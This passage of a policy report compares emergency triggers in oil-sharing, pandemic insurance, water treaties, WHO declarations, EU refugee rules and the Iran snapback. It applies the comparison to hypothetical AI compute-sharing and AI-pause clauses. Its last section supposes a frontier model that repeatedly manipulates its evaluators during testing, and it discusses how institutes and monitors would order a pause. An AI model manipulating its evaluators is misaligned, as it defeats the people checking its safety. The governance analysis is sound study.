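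Setting the duty as a share of current capacity makes it easier to bear. If an emergency disables 30 per cent of a lender's 400,000 chips, the 2 per cent it owes falls from 8,000 chips to 5,600. The influenza contracts similarly promise a percentage of vaccine as it comes off the production line. A manufacturer whose factory fails owes less, but it can't serve all its paying customers before WHO gets any vaccine.

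Members are also more likely to honour a commitment to lend compute if they expect to need a loan themselves. This could encourage countries with similar amounts of compute to keep their commitments, but it would have little effect on the United States, which would nearly always be the lender and would gain little from being able to borrow. The United States would need something else in return, such as safety commitments or investment.

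The IAEA already owns the uranium in the fuel bank, so the countries that paid for it can't keep it for their own reactors in a crisis. A computing reserve could similarly belong to an independent operator, with its chips in several countries and export permission settled before delivery. Host governments could still seize the chips or cut off the electricity. Spreading the reserve across enough countries would prevent any single government from stopping most of it, but each additional host government would have to approve the arrangement.

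## Fixed numerical triggers for oil, pandemic insurance and rivers

No country has drawn on the nuclear fuel bank, so its conditions have never been tested in a real shortage. Three other arrangements with numerical triggers have been tested in several. The oil trigger has never activated the sharing duty it was written for. The pandemic insurance paid nothing for a large Ebola outbreak and paid late for COVID-19. On the Colorado River, Mexico has taken cuts to its water every year since 2020 under a table of lake levels, without a serious dispute.

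### The 7 per cent oil trigger

When Arab producers cut their oil exports in 1973, the industrial countries could respond jointly only through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where any member could block a decision, and they failed to agree. In November 1974, sixteen of them signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. The members promised to hold emergency stocks and to share oil in a shortage.

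The agreement has three thresholds:

- If the members as a group lose 7 per cent of their supplies, each must cut its consumption by 7 per cent, and they share the oil that remains.
- If the group loses 12 per cent, each must cut its consumption by 10 per cent.
- If a single member loses more than 7 per cent, it absorbs the first 7 per cent and the others make up the rest.

An expected loss counts as well as an actual one. The loss is measured against average daily consumption over four recent quarters, called the base period. This period lags by one quarter to give governments time to collect the figures.

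Once the trigger is met, a formula determines who gives oil and who receives it:

$$\text{supply right} = \text{permitted consumption} - \text{required use of stocks}$$

$$\text{allocation right} = \text{supply right} - (\text{own production} + \text{net imports})$$

If the second result is negative, the member has to give up oil. Suppose the group normally uses 40 million barrels a day and its supply falls by 10 per cent, to 36 million. After the 7 per cent cut in consumption it may use 37.2 million, so 1.2 million a day must come from stocks. One member normally uses 4 million, produces none and can now import only 3 million. After the same cut it may use 3.72 million. If its share of the group's stock obligation is 15 per cent, it must take 0.18 million from its own stocks, which gives it a supply right of 3.54 million. That is 0.54 million barrels a day more than it can import, and the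 other members owe it the difference.

The size of the supply loss is partly an estimate, so this trigger is not fully mechanical. According to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years, staff can calculate normal supplies from statistics that governments already report. For disrupted supplies, they may have to take the oil companies' latest forecast and subtract their own estimate of what the crisis has removed. The founders accepted this because they trusted the staff more than they trusted a vote. The agency's Secretariat makes the finding, and the sharing duties begin within 24 days unless the Governing Board, on which every member sits, stops them. Stopping them takes about three-quarters of the members, with at least 60 per cent of the voting power.

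### Sweden's request in 1979

The first test came after the revolution in Iran, whose oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978. By March 1979 the group's loss was still below 7 per cent, although some members had individually lost more. The Board asked members to reduce their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of consumption. This political commitment set a total for the group but no figure for any country, so no government was accountable for a specific cut.

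In May, Sweden asked the Board to activate the trigger for single members because its shortfall was above 7 per cent. Too few members supported the request, and the Board asked the Secretariat to investigate further. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems and price controls. Several oil companies said they were willing to help, the shortage eased, and the other members never had to share oil. The IEA's 1994 history describes this as the only formal request for activation up to then.

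A government that had relied on the text might feel cheated by this. But price controls encourage companies to sell their oil elsewhere, so Sweden's shortage was partly its own doing, and sharing would have made other countries give up oil because of a Swedish domestic policy. The clause had no exception for shortages of this kind. In June 1980 the agency's Executive Director, Ulf Lantzke, supplied one in a letter to the members. He wrote that the trigger was meant for embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for strikes, ordinary market movements, the industry's routine difficulties or brief shortages. The Board later told the Secretariat to follow the letter. The agency had kept the number but added a test of causes, which takes far more judgement to apply.

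The more serious failure was that the trigger measured lost supply and not price. Oil prices doubled in 1979, to between 25 and 30 dollars a barrel, and reached about 40 dollars at the end of 1980, after Iraq and Iran had gone to war. The group's loss never came close to 7 per cent, so the sharing system didn't help members as they suffered the economic damage they had founded the agency to prevent. In the terms used here, this was a missed case. A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem, because prices rise when buyers fear a shortage and compete to fill their tanks, and a count of missing barrels doesn't measure that fear. The invented computing-time clause has the same weakness, because the price of computing time could soar while every member's capacity stayed above 70 per cent.

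### The Board's later procedure

The members kept the 7 per cent trigger and added a second procedure. A December 1981 decision requires the Board to meet promptly when a significant disruption occurs, whatever its size. A July 1984 decision created the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures, under which members release emergency stocks together and cut demand.

The 1984 decision has an open trigger, a "significant net loss of world oil supplies", which applies whether or not the loss would activate the sharing system. The Board considers the cause of the loss, its likely length, the stocks available and the probable effect on the economy, and then decides what to do. The IEA history acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, because the new procedure requires a political decision and the sharing system could start without one. Those who designed the new procedure regarded the old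 trigger as a safeguard for the worst disruptions.

The second procedure has done all the work since. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, and the agency takes each such decision after assessing the lost supply, commercial stocks and the spare capacity of producers. The 7 per cent trigger seems never to have been activated. The time from the start of the crisis to the decision has varied a great deal:

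| Decision | Crisis | Time since it began | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 1991 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | More than 5 months | 2.5 million barrels a day, partly through lower demand |
| 2 September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| 23 June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | About 4 months | 60 million barrels |
| 1 March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 5 days | 62.7 million barrels |
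| 1 April 2022 | The same | 36 days | 120 million barrels |
| 11 March 2026 | War in the Middle East | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

The Libyan war removed less than 2 per cent of the world's oil, so no plausible numerical threshold would have covered it. The second release of 2022 came before most of the loss it was meant to offset. According to Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA Member Countries agree to new emergency oil stock release* (2022), the members acted on the prospect of large disruptions to Russian production, when prices were volatile and commercial stocks were low. An open trigger let them respond in both cases. It also let them wait four months in 2011, and a member that needed oil that April had no right to demand any.

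### The release of March 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 cut shipments through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. About 20 million barrels a day passed through it in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IEA (2026) announced that all 32 of its members agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks. Governments held more than 1.2 billion barrels, and companies held another 600 million under government orders. The previous record was 182.7 million barrels, the total of two releases in 2022 (The Indian Express, *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil*, 2026).

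The agency's public statements describe an assessment followed by a vote, but do not mention the 7 per cent test. If the Secretariat calculated the test, it doesn't seem to have published the result.

The test may well have been met. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026) reported on 12 March that Gulf producers had to cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. That is 9.5 per cent of the about 105 million barrels a day the world used in 2025, before counting any extra production elsewhere. From March to September, world output averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, or 7.6 per cent of 2025 use, according to Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026).

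These are world figures, but the agreement's thresholds apply to the members' own supplies. The members include the United States and Canada, which are large oil producers, so the group may have lost a smaller share of its supply than the world did. But under the agency's 1994 manual, the Secretariat assumes that members lose supplies in proportion to the world when detailed company data are missing. On that assumption, the group was slightly over the threshold. Japan buys nearly all its crude from the Middle East and could probably have passed the threshold for single members.

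Still, the governments had good reasons not to use the older system. It would have obliged every member to cut consumption by 7 per cent and put officials in charge of allocating oil, when markets were already moving it to where it was scarce. The IEA credits three adjustments with offsetting the loss: withdrawals from stocks, which averaged 3.8 million barrels a day worldwide in the first months, new routes and suppliers (mainly the United States), and quick changes by refineries. The flexible procedure also lets each country contribute in its own way. Some countries in the Americas counted extra production as a contribution, according to the IEA (2026), while European members mostly released refined products.

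The March decision was weak in a different way, because it fixed the total but let each member release its share over a period that suited its own circumstances. Within days, members had submitted plans for 412 million barrels (IEA, 2026). By 6 November they had released 349 million, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*. That is about 1.5 million barrels a day over eight months, less than a fifth of the average loss.

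By the autumn, governments disagreed about what they had promised. Diesel prices had reached records, and President Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other countries released more. On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release up to 100 million barrels. EU governments understood this as the rest of the March pledge, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. Analysts at JPMorgan also doubted that it was new oil, as Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reported.

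The Board met on 15 October and agreed to speed up the remaining releases, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel. It set no timetable for finishing them (Schuler, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, 2026). It confirmed that the total would pass 400 million barrels, because some members had released more than they pledged or planned to (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026).

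The release has no exit condition either. In November the agency expected the oil market to return to surplus before the end of the year, yet members planned to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, at about twice the pace of September and October. Diesel is still scarce, which is a reason to continue, but the 1974 agreement has a better way of deciding when to stop. Once sharing has begun, the Secretariat recalculates the loss every month, and if it no longer meets the threshold, the duties end unless the Board votes to keep them. The members could have adopted this rule without the rest of the old system.

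### Pandemic insurance

The oil agreement produced no action in 1979, partly because governments could decline to support a request. An insurance contract removes that choice by fixing when money is due. The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries with a serious outbreak. The facility was a response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. The Bank estimated that such a facility could have released 100 million dollars in July 2014, three months before money on that scale arrived. Cases grew tenfold in those three months.

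The facility had a cash fund, which could pay out on the advice of experts, and a larger insurance component worth 425 million dollars. The Bank bought this insurance from private investors through bonds and similar contracts. The bonds came in two classes, worth 225 million and 95 million dollars. If an outbreak met the conditions, investors would lose some or all of their investment, and the money would go to the affected countries. In return, investors received interest of 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, which came to about 25 million dollars a year. Japan and Germany paid most of the cost.

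The conditions depended on the disease. For Ebola and related viruses the main ones were:

- at least 250 deaths in the countries the facility covered;
- at least 20 of these deaths in a second country;
- a number of cases that was still growing.

The payment was 45 million dollars at 250 deaths, 90 million at 750 and 150 million at 2,500. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculation from WHO's published figures.

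In August 2018 an Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It lasted almost two years and killed 2,287 people, more than any other Ebola outbreak except the West African epidemic. The insurance paid nothing because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died in Uganda, where the outbreak had spread. If 20 people had died there, Congo's death toll would have been high enough for the 90 million dollar payment. The facility's cash fund, which had no such condition, gave about 61 million dollars for Ebola in Congo.

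Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, criticised the insurance in a 2019 *Nature* article, *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola*. Waiting for 250 deaths and spread to a second country defeats the purpose of early funding, because an outbreak is cheapest to stop while it is small and in one place. Responders who succeeded in containing an outbreak at the border would have received no payout as a result.

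COVID-19 did not meet all the conditions until 31 March 2020. For a coronavirus, at least twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. Counted from 31 December 2019, when China reported the first cases to WHO, this period ended on 24 March, almost eight weeks after WHO had declared an international emergency. The data met the remaining conditions a week later. In late April the facility allocated a total of 195.84 million dollars to 64 of the poorest countries, an average of about 3 million each. This total was the most that the insurance could pay for a coronavirus. The World Bank had already announced 12 billion dollars of its own support at the beginning of March, about sixty times as much, without a numerical trigger.

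The Bank's defence was that investors would not have bought anything with a vaguer trigger. Investors have to estimate how likely they are to lose their money, which they can do only if the trigger uses published data and leaves nobody free to decide whether it has been met. If the trigger had been "a serious outbreak", they would have worried that the Bank or WHO, neither of which would bear the loss, would declare one under political pressure. They would then have stayed away or demanded a much higher return.

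This is a convincing argument for having a numerical trigger, but it doesn't justify these particular numbers. An investor can price a trigger of 100 deaths in one country just as well as a trigger of 250 deaths in two. The insurance would have cost more with the lower trigger because it would have paid out more often. The donors had to choose between cheap cover for rare catastrophes and expensive cover for early outbreaks, and they chose the cheap cover even though they had advertised the facility as fast. The waiting period is harder to defend, although it gave the modellers time to tell a growing outbreak from a brief one.

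The argument is also weak where no investors are involved. States that promise each other computing time have to persuade only each other, and they could accept a looser condition if they trusted whoever applied it. The argument would be stronger if an AI agreement sold bonds to finance its emergency payments or bought insurance against damage from an AI incident.

The bonds expired in July 2020, and the Bank dropped its plans for a second issue. The Pandemic Fund, which it has hosted since 2022, mainly gives grants to help countries prepare, and these don't depend on an outbreak or a death toll.

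### The Rio Grande

The United States and Mexico share two large rivers under a 1944 treaty. The United States is upstream on the Colorado and owes water to Mexico. Much of the water in the lower Rio Grande comes from Mexican tributaries, and Mexico owes a share of it to the United States. The treaty excuses full delivery on both rivers during "extraordinary drought" but does not define the phrase. The two governments have since added numerical triggers for the Colorado but not for the Rio Grande, so the two rivers offer one of the closest comparisons available between a precise trigger and an open one.

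Mexico must give the United States a third of the flow from six tributaries. This must average at least 350,000 acre-feet (about 432 million cubic metres) a year over each five-year cycle, or 1.75 million acre-feet in total. If extraordinary drought or a serious accident to its waterworks makes it difficult to deliver that much, Mexico may make up the shortfall during the next cycle.

So the drought clause only postpones the debt. Another clause cancels it if the American share of storage in at least two of the main border reservoirs is full. The cycle then ends at once and all debts count as settled. A hurricane can fill that storage in a few days, which gives Mexico a reason to hold water back early in a cycle and hope for rain.

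Mexico ended the 1992–1997 cycle about a million acre-feet short, ran another deficit in the next cycle, and did not finish repaying until 2005. It blamed drought. Texas farmers replied that Mexico had kept filling its own reservoirs and irrigating crops in the state of Chihuahua. Some brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement, which a tribunal dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. In 2020, farmers in Chihuahua seized a dam to stop the government from sending water north, and a woman died after the National Guard opened fire. Mexico met that year's deadline three days early by transferring water it already held in the border reservoirs.

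In the cycle that ended on 24 October 2025, Mexico delivered about 885,000 acre-feet, half of what it owed. The Mexican government cited years of severe drought and said it had the right to repay later. American officials said Mexico was violating the treaty. The two governments disagreed about whether Mexico could lawfully postpone the remaining deliveries, which the treaty text does not settle. Neither disputed the volume delivered, because gauges measure the flow and both countries see the readings.

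Tariff threats settled the matter for the time being. President Trump threatened tariffs in April 2025, and Mexico promised extra water. In December he threatened a further 5 per cent tariff, and within a week Mexico agreed to release 202,000 acre-feet. In February 2026 the two governments announced that Mexico would deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet each year of the new cycle and would follow a separate plan to deliver the water it already owed. The yearly minimum matters because a shortfall will now show after one year instead of five. But the announcement did not define "extraordinary drought".

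With a definition, both governments could have determined whether Mexico was in breach, but Mexico would have had no more water to deliver. To repay 865,000 acre-feet and meet the new quota, Mexico would have to deliver about 523,000 acre-feet a year, three times its average in the last cycle.

### The Colorado

The treaty guarantees Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year. In extraordinary drought, the United States may reduce this "in the same proportion" as it reduces its own use. American governments never invoked the clause, even after the river's flow began to fall around 2000. But as Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, shrank, the United States adopted rules in 2007 that tied cuts in Arizona and Nevada to the lake's level. This raised the question of how much Mexico's deliveries would be cut.

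The United States and Mexico answered this question through minutes, which are binding decisions under the treaty that need no new ratification. Minute 319, of November 2012, set Mexico's cuts according to Lake Mead's surface elevation. Minute 323, of September 2017, kept those cuts and added further savings, which Mexico leaves in the lake and can recover if the level rises enough. The savings took effect once the American states agreed to similar ones in 2019.

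| Lake Mead's elevation (feet) | Mexico's cut under Minute 319 (acre-feet a year) | Cut and savings under Minute 323 (acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | None | 41,000 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 70,000 | 104,000 |
| 1,040 to 1,045 | 70,000 | 146,000 |
| 1,035 to 1,040 | 70,000 | 154,000 |
| 1,030 to 1,035 | 70,000 | 162,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,030 | 70,000 | 171,000 |
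| Below 1,025 | 125,000 | 275,000 |

The minutes also give Mexico extra water when the lake is high. Each August the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, forecasts the lake's level on the following 1 January, and the forecast determines the next year's deliveries. Farmers in the Mexicali valley therefore know more than four months before the year begins how much water they will get.

Mexico gave up 41,000 acre-feet in each of 2020 and 2021, 80,000 in 2022, 104,000 in 2023, and 80,000 in each year from 2024 to 2026, for a total of 506,000 acre-feet over seven years. Neither government had to declare an extraordinary drought or accuse the other of wrongdoing.

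The table has the usual faults of a precise trigger. When the forecast drops from just above 1,045 feet to just below it, Mexico loses another 42,000 acre-feet, although the lake has hardly changed. The party that measures the level can also change it. In 2022 the Bureau kept 480,000 acre-feet upstream in Lake Powell to protect the dam there. That lowered Lake Mead, but the Bureau set the next year's cuts as if the water had reached it. This was fair to Mexico and the lower states, but it required the Bureau to use judgment rather than rely on the elevation alone.

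The required cuts also turned out to be too small, even though the trigger worked without dispute. In June 2022 the head of the Bureau told Congress that the river's users needed to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet a year, many times what the table required of Mexico and much more than all existing cuts combined. The American states eventually agreed to save more, and Mexico promised a further 400,000 acre-feet by the end of 2026 under Minute 330.

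### How far the rivers are comparable

Sharing the Colorado has gone better than sharing the Rio Grande for several reasons besides the wording of the agreements. Lakes Mead and Powell were built to hold several years of the Colorado's flow, so in a dry year the lakes fall long before deliveries run short. The Rio Grande's Mexican tributaries have much less storage, and their flow depends heavily on a few storms. The cuts on the Colorado have also been small, which makes them much easier for governments to keep to. They have never passed 7 per cent of Mexico's allocation, while the last Rio Grande cycle ended 50 per cent short.

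Mexico also benefited from agreeing. A 2010 earthquake had damaged its canals, leaving it with water it could not use and wanted to store in Lake Mead. The minutes allowed this, and the United States paid for repairs and conservation in Mexico. The United States has offered less on the Rio Grande, where Mexico owes it water. Making "extraordinary drought" harder to prove would shift water from Chihuahua's farmers to Texas farmers, and making it easier would do the reverse.

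The Colorado's history is another reason not to give the wording too much credit. The same undefined phrase applied there on its own from 1944 to 2012 and caused no dispute over quantity, because the United States always had enough water to deliver in full. The minutes replaced the phrase shortly before anyone needed to use it, while the lake was still above 1,075 feet and neither side knew when the first cut would come.

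Minute 323 expires on 31 December 2026, and so do the main American rules that its table follows. The seven states that share the river missed deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026 to agree on their own future cuts, and Mexico's cuts are hard to settle until they do. The treaty has no end date, so unless a new minute replaces Minute 323, the guarantee of 1.5 million acre-feet continues and can again be reduced only for "extraordinary drought". A 10 per cent cut in American use would then reduce Mexico's guarantee by 150,000 acre-feet, but the treaty doesn't specify which year's use to measure the 10 per cent against.

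## Who declares that the condition has been met

Under the 1944 water treaty, the American and Mexican governments have to agree that there is an "extraordinary drought", and no independent body has the power to declare one. On the Rio Grande, the two governments often disagree. How usable an open trigger is depends on the rule for deciding that it has been met, and drafters have several to choose from.

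### Six ways to decide

| Who decides | Who can stall | Who can abuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Each party for itself | A party that owes a duty | A party that gains by claiming the condition is met |
| All parties, by consensus | Any one of them | A party that sells its consent for a favour |
| A qualified majority | A minority large enough to block | A majority that makes others pay |
| An expert body | Governments that refuse to appoint or fund its members | Experts with a stake in the result |
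| A single official | The official | The official, or states with a hold over them |
| Nobody: the measure starts unless the parties block it | Only a group large enough to block | Whoever may start the clock |

World trade law has an example of the first rule. A government may restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security, and in 2018 the United States cited national security when it put tariffs on steel from Canada, an ally. A government can also stall an expert body, as the United States did by blocking new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case.

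The last rule in the table, which the IEA's oil-sharing agreement uses, reverses the usual burden.

The table shows the trade-offs of each voting rule in a hypothetical agreement with five members, each of which judges a case correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The last column assumes that one member, whose own company would have to stop, always votes no.

| Rule | Duty starts when it should | Duty starts when it shouldn't | Starts when it should, with one member always opposed |
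|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Three of five must agree | 94% | 6% | 82% |
| Starts unless four object | 99% | 26% | 97% |
| Starts unless all five object | 99.97% | 67% | 99.8% |

Consensus produces almost no false alarms but misses two-thirds of the real cases, and it misses all of them once a member has a reason to refuse. A simple majority produces few false alarms and misses few real cases. But real governments don't judge independently. Allies vote together and often rely on the same intelligence, so five votes may amount to two or three separate opinions.

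### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, one official, WHO's Director-General, decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A government that detects an outbreak first answers four questions: whether its effect on health is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations* lists three elements that the Director-General then considers: international spread, the risk to public health in other countries, and the need for a coordinated response.

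The country with the outbreak has a say in whether an emergency is declared but cannot veto the decision. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended rules, under which the Director-General first consults that country. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

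Critics have more often accused WHO Directors-General of waiting too long than of acting too soon. In 2014 WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak and after nearly 1,000 deaths. In January 2020 the emergency committee split over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General waited another week before declaring an emergency. He can also overrule the committee, as he did in July 2022 when he declared an emergency over mpox although nine of its fifteen members were opposed.

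One official can act on far less evidence than a numerical trigger requires. On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (WAM, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency*, 2026). Congo had reported 80 suspected deaths and eight laboratory-confirmed cases, and Uganda had one death (Mehr News, *WHO declares public health emergency over Ebola in Africa*, 2026). The World Bank's old pandemic insurance, which used numerical triggers, would have paid nothing at that point.

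Governments accept this much discretion partly because a declaration obliges them to do very little. It leads to temporary recommendations, which countries may ignore. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* points out that WHO can't compel a country to act, and that eleven of the 196 states covered by the Regulations, including the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments.

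Until those amendments, the only choice was whether to declare a full emergency. *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) describes how complaints about this became pressing during COVID-19. Both the expert committee and the Director-General called the yes-or-no choice too restrictive, and some governments proposed a traffic-light system with an amber level below a full emergency.

The negotiators dropped the intermediate level of alert and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing international emergency. A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The first three are that the disease has spread widely to several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition.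 The fourth is that the disease requires rapid international action across government and society. All four conditions are open triggers. The words "at high risk" let the Director-General act before the damage is done, which the insurance did not allow.

Zhang and Guo defend the choice of a higher alert level over an amber one. They argue that an amber alert would have added little information, because WHO already publishes early warnings, and that the real problem is that too few governments are willing to spend money early. They cite a 2021 review which found that most countries stepped up their response to COVID-19 substantially only after the Director-General had called it a pandemic, a word that had no legal status under the Regulations at the time. Their critics reply that a higher level does nothing about alarms that come too late. That seems right, but the higher level at least lets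 WHO raise an alarm without exaggerating. In May 2026 it declared an Ebola emergency but found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The expert committee rated the risk as high in the region and low worldwide, according to Health Policy Watch.

The new pandemic emergency level may be harder to declare when more depends on it. Zhang and Guo expect a declaration to activate parts of the 2025 pandemic agreement, including those on sharing technology and distributing vaccines. Companies and governments would then be asked to give something up, so they would have a reason to lobby the Director-General against declaring an emergency. WHO had similar trouble after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when a backlash against its expanded authority led to reforms that separated national measures from its global alert phases.

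An official can also find it hard to end an emergency, because anyone who ends one takes the blame if the disease comes back. WHO declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, and its committee held its 45th meeting on polio in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The Regulations do not allow temporary recommendations to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. Yet the polio recommendations have lasted twelve years, presumably because WHO treats each review as a fresh decision.

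### "Mass influx" in the European Union

The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in 2001, after the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo. In a "mass influx" of displaced people, member states must give the whole group residence permits, access to work and other help without examining each asylum claim first. The directive describes a mass influx as the arrival of a large number of displaced people from a specific country or area, but doesn't specify how many.

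The Council, which represents the member governments, decides whether there is a mass influx. It needs a qualified majority, at present 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. It can vote only on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission must examine a member state's request for a proposal but can decline to make the proposal. Either the Commission or a large enough minority of governments can therefore block the clause.

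For twenty years the process never got past the first stage. Italy and Malta called for temporary protection in 2011, when tens of thousands of people crossed the sea from Tunisia and Libya. In 2015 about a million people reached Europe by sea, roughly half of them Syrians. The Syrians were surely a large number of displaced people from a specific country, yet the Commission proposed nothing under the directive.

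Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By 1 March, more than 650,000 people had reached the EU. The Commission made its proposal on 2 March, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 4 March, eight days after the invasion began.

The wording and the voting rule were the same in 2015 and 2022, so they can't explain why the trigger was used only in 2022. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, so a refusal would not have kept them out. Poland and Hungary, which had resisted sharing responsibility for refugees in 2015, were now among the first countries to receive them. Most governments also wanted to support Ukraine against Russia. An open trigger that depends on a political decision can evidently work within days when the deciding governments want the result, even after going unused for decades because they didn't.

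A numerical threshold might have forced a declaration in 2015, but governments would probably not have complied. That September, the Council outvoted four members, including Hungary, to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other EU countries. Hungary took none, even after losing a case at the EU's highest court. A majority can declare that a condition has been met, but it depends on the outvoted members to carry out the decision.

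### The 30-day clock on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted United Nations sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke the limits, but a normal resolution to do so would have faced a Russian or Chinese veto. Security Council Resolution 2231 solved this by putting the opposite question to the vote:

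1. A state taking part in the deal tells the Security Council that another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so one Western government was enough to restore the sanctions. The resolution that set up the procedure did not define "significant non-performance", but the procedure could run without a definition because the complaining state judged for itself whether the breach was significant. The deal provided for earlier talks, which would take about five weeks unless extended.

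The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran under the resolution endorsing the nuclear deal. It had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it argued that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected this, and most governments ignored the American announcement that the sanctions were back. The drafters had specified how many days the process would take but not whether a state that had left the deal could still start it.

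Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They pointed to a stockpile of enriched uranium many times larger than the 2015 nuclear deal allowed, some of it enriched to 60 per cent against a limit of 3.67. They had offered to postpone the step if Iran resumed negotiations and let inspectors back in. They also had little time left, because the procedure was due to expire on 18 October.

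On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, as the text provided.

Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not properly completed the earlier talks and had lost the right to complain by failing to meet their own commitments under the deal. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute process in January 2020 and that Iran had broken the limits for years. In October Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that they considered its restrictions over.

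The 30-day rule produced a decision on time, when the usual procedure would have produced none. It could not make the losing side accept that decision, and sanctions that Russia and China don't recognise are much weaker. The power would also have been easy to abuse, because a participant with a trivial complaint could have brought back every sanction.

A default of this kind carries less risk in a sharing agreement. Under the hypothetical computing-time clause, a loan could begin 30 days after a member reported a shortage unless the others voted to refuse it. If the report proved false a month into the loan, a partner that had lent 8,000 chips would have lost computing time worth about $17 million, at $3 per chip per hour, which the borrower could repay.

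### When the leading state's own developer meets the condition

A halt to AI development causes greater losses, which are harder to recover. Suppose an American company has the most capable model in the world, about eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. During testing, the model repeatedly manipulates its evaluators, and an agreement requires a pause if a model poses an "unacceptable risk". A six-month pause would use up most of the American lead. The US government then has a reason to argue that the condition hasn't been met, and the Chinese government has a reason to argue that it has, whatever either thinks of the model.

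Scholefield and colleagues would let an international network of AI safety institutes order the pause. The institutes know how to test models, and several already exist, so a network could start work sooner than a new agency. The paper lists institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

The outcome would depend on the network's voting rule. If those seven institutes decided by consensus, the American one could block the pause. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and its staff would find it very hard to vote against the administration they work for. If they decided by simple majority, four foreign institutes could halt the work of an American company. The network could also exclude the company's home institute from the vote because of its conflict of interest. That would remove the veto, but an American company would still obey a foreign institute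 only if American law required it to. China is not on the list, and it would be unlikely to let a group made up mostly of American allies halt its own companies.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives the job to a new technical body under an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Take an American run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which needs permission under the draft. The result depends on when the dispute begins:

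- Before the run starts, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. China alone can prevent it.
- During the run, the technical body can order a pause if monitors see worrying capabilities. The United States alone can veto the order.
- If the run turns out to exceed the $10^{24}$ cap, the party that discovers this must report it and halt the run, which can resume only with the technical body's approval. China can veto that approval.

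A veto therefore preserves whatever the agreement treats as the default. In the MIRI draft this usually favours restraint, as its drafters want, and a complete deadlock would leave the cap in place. The exception is the pause order, the only one of the three decisions with an open trigger, because deadlock there lets a worrying run continue. The draft could fix this by requiring a monitored run to stop at set points and continue only with both countries' approval. Each country could then hold up every large run by the other, but the draft already gives them that power before a run starts.

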